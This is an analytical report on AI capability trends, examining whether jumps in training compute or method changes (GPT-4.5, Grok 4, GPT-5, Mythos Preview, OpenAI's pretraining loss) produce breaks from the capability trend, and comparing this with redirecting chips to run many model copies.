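### GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5

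Three models from 2025 show that capability can follow compute only loosely. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) helps compare them by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was probably the company's largest pretraining run up to then. It scored 137.6 in Epoch AI's data, about 2 points above the trend for models without much reinforcement learning. Those models had been improving by about 6 points a year, so GPT-4.5 was about four months ahead of that trend. But OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering, had scored 142.7 two months earlier.

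xAI's Grok 4, then the largest known run, scored 146.9, about 2 points below the frontier trend at the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, who says xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result. Some observers there suspect that Grok 4 lacked the better algorithms that other companies were developing.

GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, though OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. That was 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which came out less than six months earlier. At 6 points a year, the older kind of model would have taken about two years to improve that much.

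Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a much cheaper way to improve its models. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New post-training methods based on reinforcement learning let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate and depends on the benchmark.

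OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't because the methods needed a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on large models, and because competitors were pressing it to release something soon. A developer that suddenly redirected its chips would likewise have more compute but no extra time to learn how to use it well.

These cases are weaker evidence against scale than they look, because developers could make such gains with little extra compute only for a time. When post-training used 1% of a model's compute, a developer could triple it with almost no effect on the total. Once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it takes about as much compute as a much larger run. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra almost certainly did.

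When developers switched to reasoning, they redirected compute within their training runs to a use where it did more good. The switch produced the clearest break in Epoch's data. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds no such break in one of its four measures, which is based on a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. According to a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, part of the recent acceleration is a one-time effect of reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale, and it moves the longer trend forward by less than a year.

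### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is a better candidate for a jump caused by a large run. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, its models had been improving by about 15.7 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses the company's graph to estimate a gain of about 8 points in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier trend would have produced a gain of 2.6 points, so Mythos Preview was 5 to 6 points above the trend, or about four months ahead of it.

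Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind.
- Anthropic increased its training compute by an unusually large amount.
- The model learned general skills for working on long tasks, which would keep speeding up progress.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

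Todd finds the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Opus 4.7, a smaller model released nine days later, was back on the old trend. One would expect this if size had caused most of the jump, because a better method would probably have helped both models, unless it was developed too late to be used in Opus 4.7.

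AI assistance is the least likely cause. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and attributed those advances to human research done without much help from AI. Todd estimates that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, far too little to explain the jump. Anthropic's account is also some evidence that compute was not the only cause, since the company attributes at least some of the gains to research. But it has not disclosed what the research was.

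Another possibility is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late. nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, so both companies may have had the same speed-up at different times. This would explain why Anthropic's later models kept improving quickly, but not why Mythos Preview was so far ahead of Opus 4.7.

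A jump combined with a faster trend may best explain the scores of Anthropic's models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a graph of these scores, including those of unreleased models, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR. A jump at Mythos fits the data well if the trend after it is also 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone.

The jump is hard to see in industry-wide figures. Epoch's public data do not include Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below the frontier trend in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5, a larger model, was half a point above it in June. If an unusually large run caused most of the jump, that run moved Anthropic from slightly behind the frontier to slightly ahead of it. The same jump would have been much more visible if the developer had already had the best model.

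### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what modern AI can do comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, so tracking how well models predict is the key to understanding progress.

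*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law, loss should instead fall a little more slowly each year if compute grows steadily and methods stay the same.

Part of the break could be measurement error. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of test data, and that after GPT-4 it changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the graph's shape may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

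If the break is real, larger runs probably explain some of it. OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved for years, and GPT-5.2 was close to GPT-4 in loss. In 2025, Epoch noted that most leading models since GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, had used less than about 6e25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. If the same was true of GPT-5.2, the training compute of OpenAI's main model grew more than 16-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in less than a year. That would be close to the sudden jump in compute considered here, though much of the increase may have been in reinforcement learning, which does not affect the pretraining loss.

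gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation along these lines. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. When it solved its pretraining problems around March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once and then quickly do several larger runs. gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but thinks that any other explanation has to do better.

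Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from compute and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help considerably in answering the question. Anthropic's record does not answer it either. Kaplan describes loss as an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss cannot measure what reinforcement learning adds.

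The break in loss has not produced a similar break in measured capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note of 5 December in which METR tries to explain why the ECI and another index, the MCI, stayed on trend. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. A model could then have much better pretraining than an earlier one but benefit less from long reasoning. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

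This is probably the best evidence on what a sudden jump in compute would do. Pretraining improved several times faster than before, partly because of larger runs, but the overall indices kept rising at about the same rate. Some abilities may still have changed abruptly, since an average over many benchmarks can hide a large advance in one field, such as mathematics.

If better methods caused most of the fall in loss, steady growth in chips is much weaker assurance of steady progress. Methods can improve suddenly without any change in compute, as they did in 2024. A developer with a much better method would also gain more from using it in an ordinary run than from a larger run with the old method. Redirected chips would most help a developer that already had a better method and had tested it on smaller runs.

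### How large a break could be

The recent rate of progress gives a rough estimate of the effect of extra compute on capability. Effective compute is growing about 12-fold a year, so a sixfold jump equals 0.72 years of progress (log 6 ÷ log 12). The table converts this into ECI points at the two rates in Epoch's data.

| Increase in compute | Years of progress | Points at 6 a year | Points at 14 a year |
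|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.4 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 times | 0.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 times | 1.2 | 7 | 17 |

The slower rate better fits a run that mostly adds pretraining. The faster rate applies if reinforcement learning grows in proportion and there are enough good tasks for it. If Anthropic made Mythos about five times as large as its previous models, its gain of 5 to 6 points is within the range these two rates give.

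A new frontier model can be several points off the trend through ordinary variation. For June 2026, Epoch's 90% prediction interval runs from 3 points below the trend to 5 above it. A sixfold jump in compute would be hard to distinguish from this variation at the slower rate, but would clearly be a break from the trend at the faster rate. If only half of the developer's chips were usable, the jump would be threefold, and a break would be doubtful even at the faster rate.

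Some methods work better at larger scale, which could make the gain bigger than the table suggests. In a made-up example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), using only part of a model for each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 1e20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 1e25 FLOP. A developer that suddenly trained at a much larger scale might benefit from several such methods at once, but one of its usual methods might also stop working.

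Engineers reduce that risk by testing first. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who says a company wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it spends heavily on a run. A prepared developer could do most of this testing in trial runs. A government that combined several companies' chips would have less chance to test, and its larger increase in compute would take it further beyond anything its engineers had tried.

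A sixfold jump in compute by a well-prepared leading developer could plausibly produce a visible break from the capability trend, but most of the evidence points to a modest one. A hurried run or one by a developer with weaker methods would more likely end up like Grok 4. Jumps of 20 times or more should be visible at either rate if the run works, but they depend more on scarce data and untested methods.

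### Running more copies instead

The same chips could run more copies of an existing model. Todd estimates that one H100 can run about ten workers with the abilities of GPT-5, and that all the world's compute could do the work of about 100 million such workers. At ten per H100, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 could have run about 17 million workers. Half of that compute was already serving customers, so moving it to other work would have provided almost 9 million. Larger models need more chips per copy, so the numbers would be lower for today's best models.

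A developer could redirect chips in this way within days, without committing to a 100-day training run. It could assign the copies to one urgent project, such as finding flaws in software, or to AI research.

How much the copies would speed up AI research depends on how soon the research runs short of compute for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, judges that additional labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of AI progress without compute becoming a bottleneck. He takes this as evidence against the strongest claims that compute limits research, but thinks a bottleneck could still appear later.

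Greenblatt's model, in which the speed of progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55, allows a rough comparison between faster research and a larger training run. Ten times as much research labour, with the same compute for experiments, would make research about 3.5 times as fast. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient in a year, 100 days at that speed would make them about 2.1 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. With Davidson's twofold speed-up, they would be about 1.35 times as efficient.

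By this measure, a run three to six times as large would improve a single model more than the better algorithms would. But the algorithms would also improve every later model, and the company could keep the copies working after the 100 days. By the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, a run six times as large also trains a model with 2.4 times as many parameters, so the same chips can run fewer than half as many copies of it.

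For work outside AI research, the copies could easily matter more than one better model. If a company or government moved several million copies to a single task, the amount of work AI did on it could rise suddenly without any model becoming more capable. The smoothness argument does not rule this out, because it concerns only how capable the best models are.
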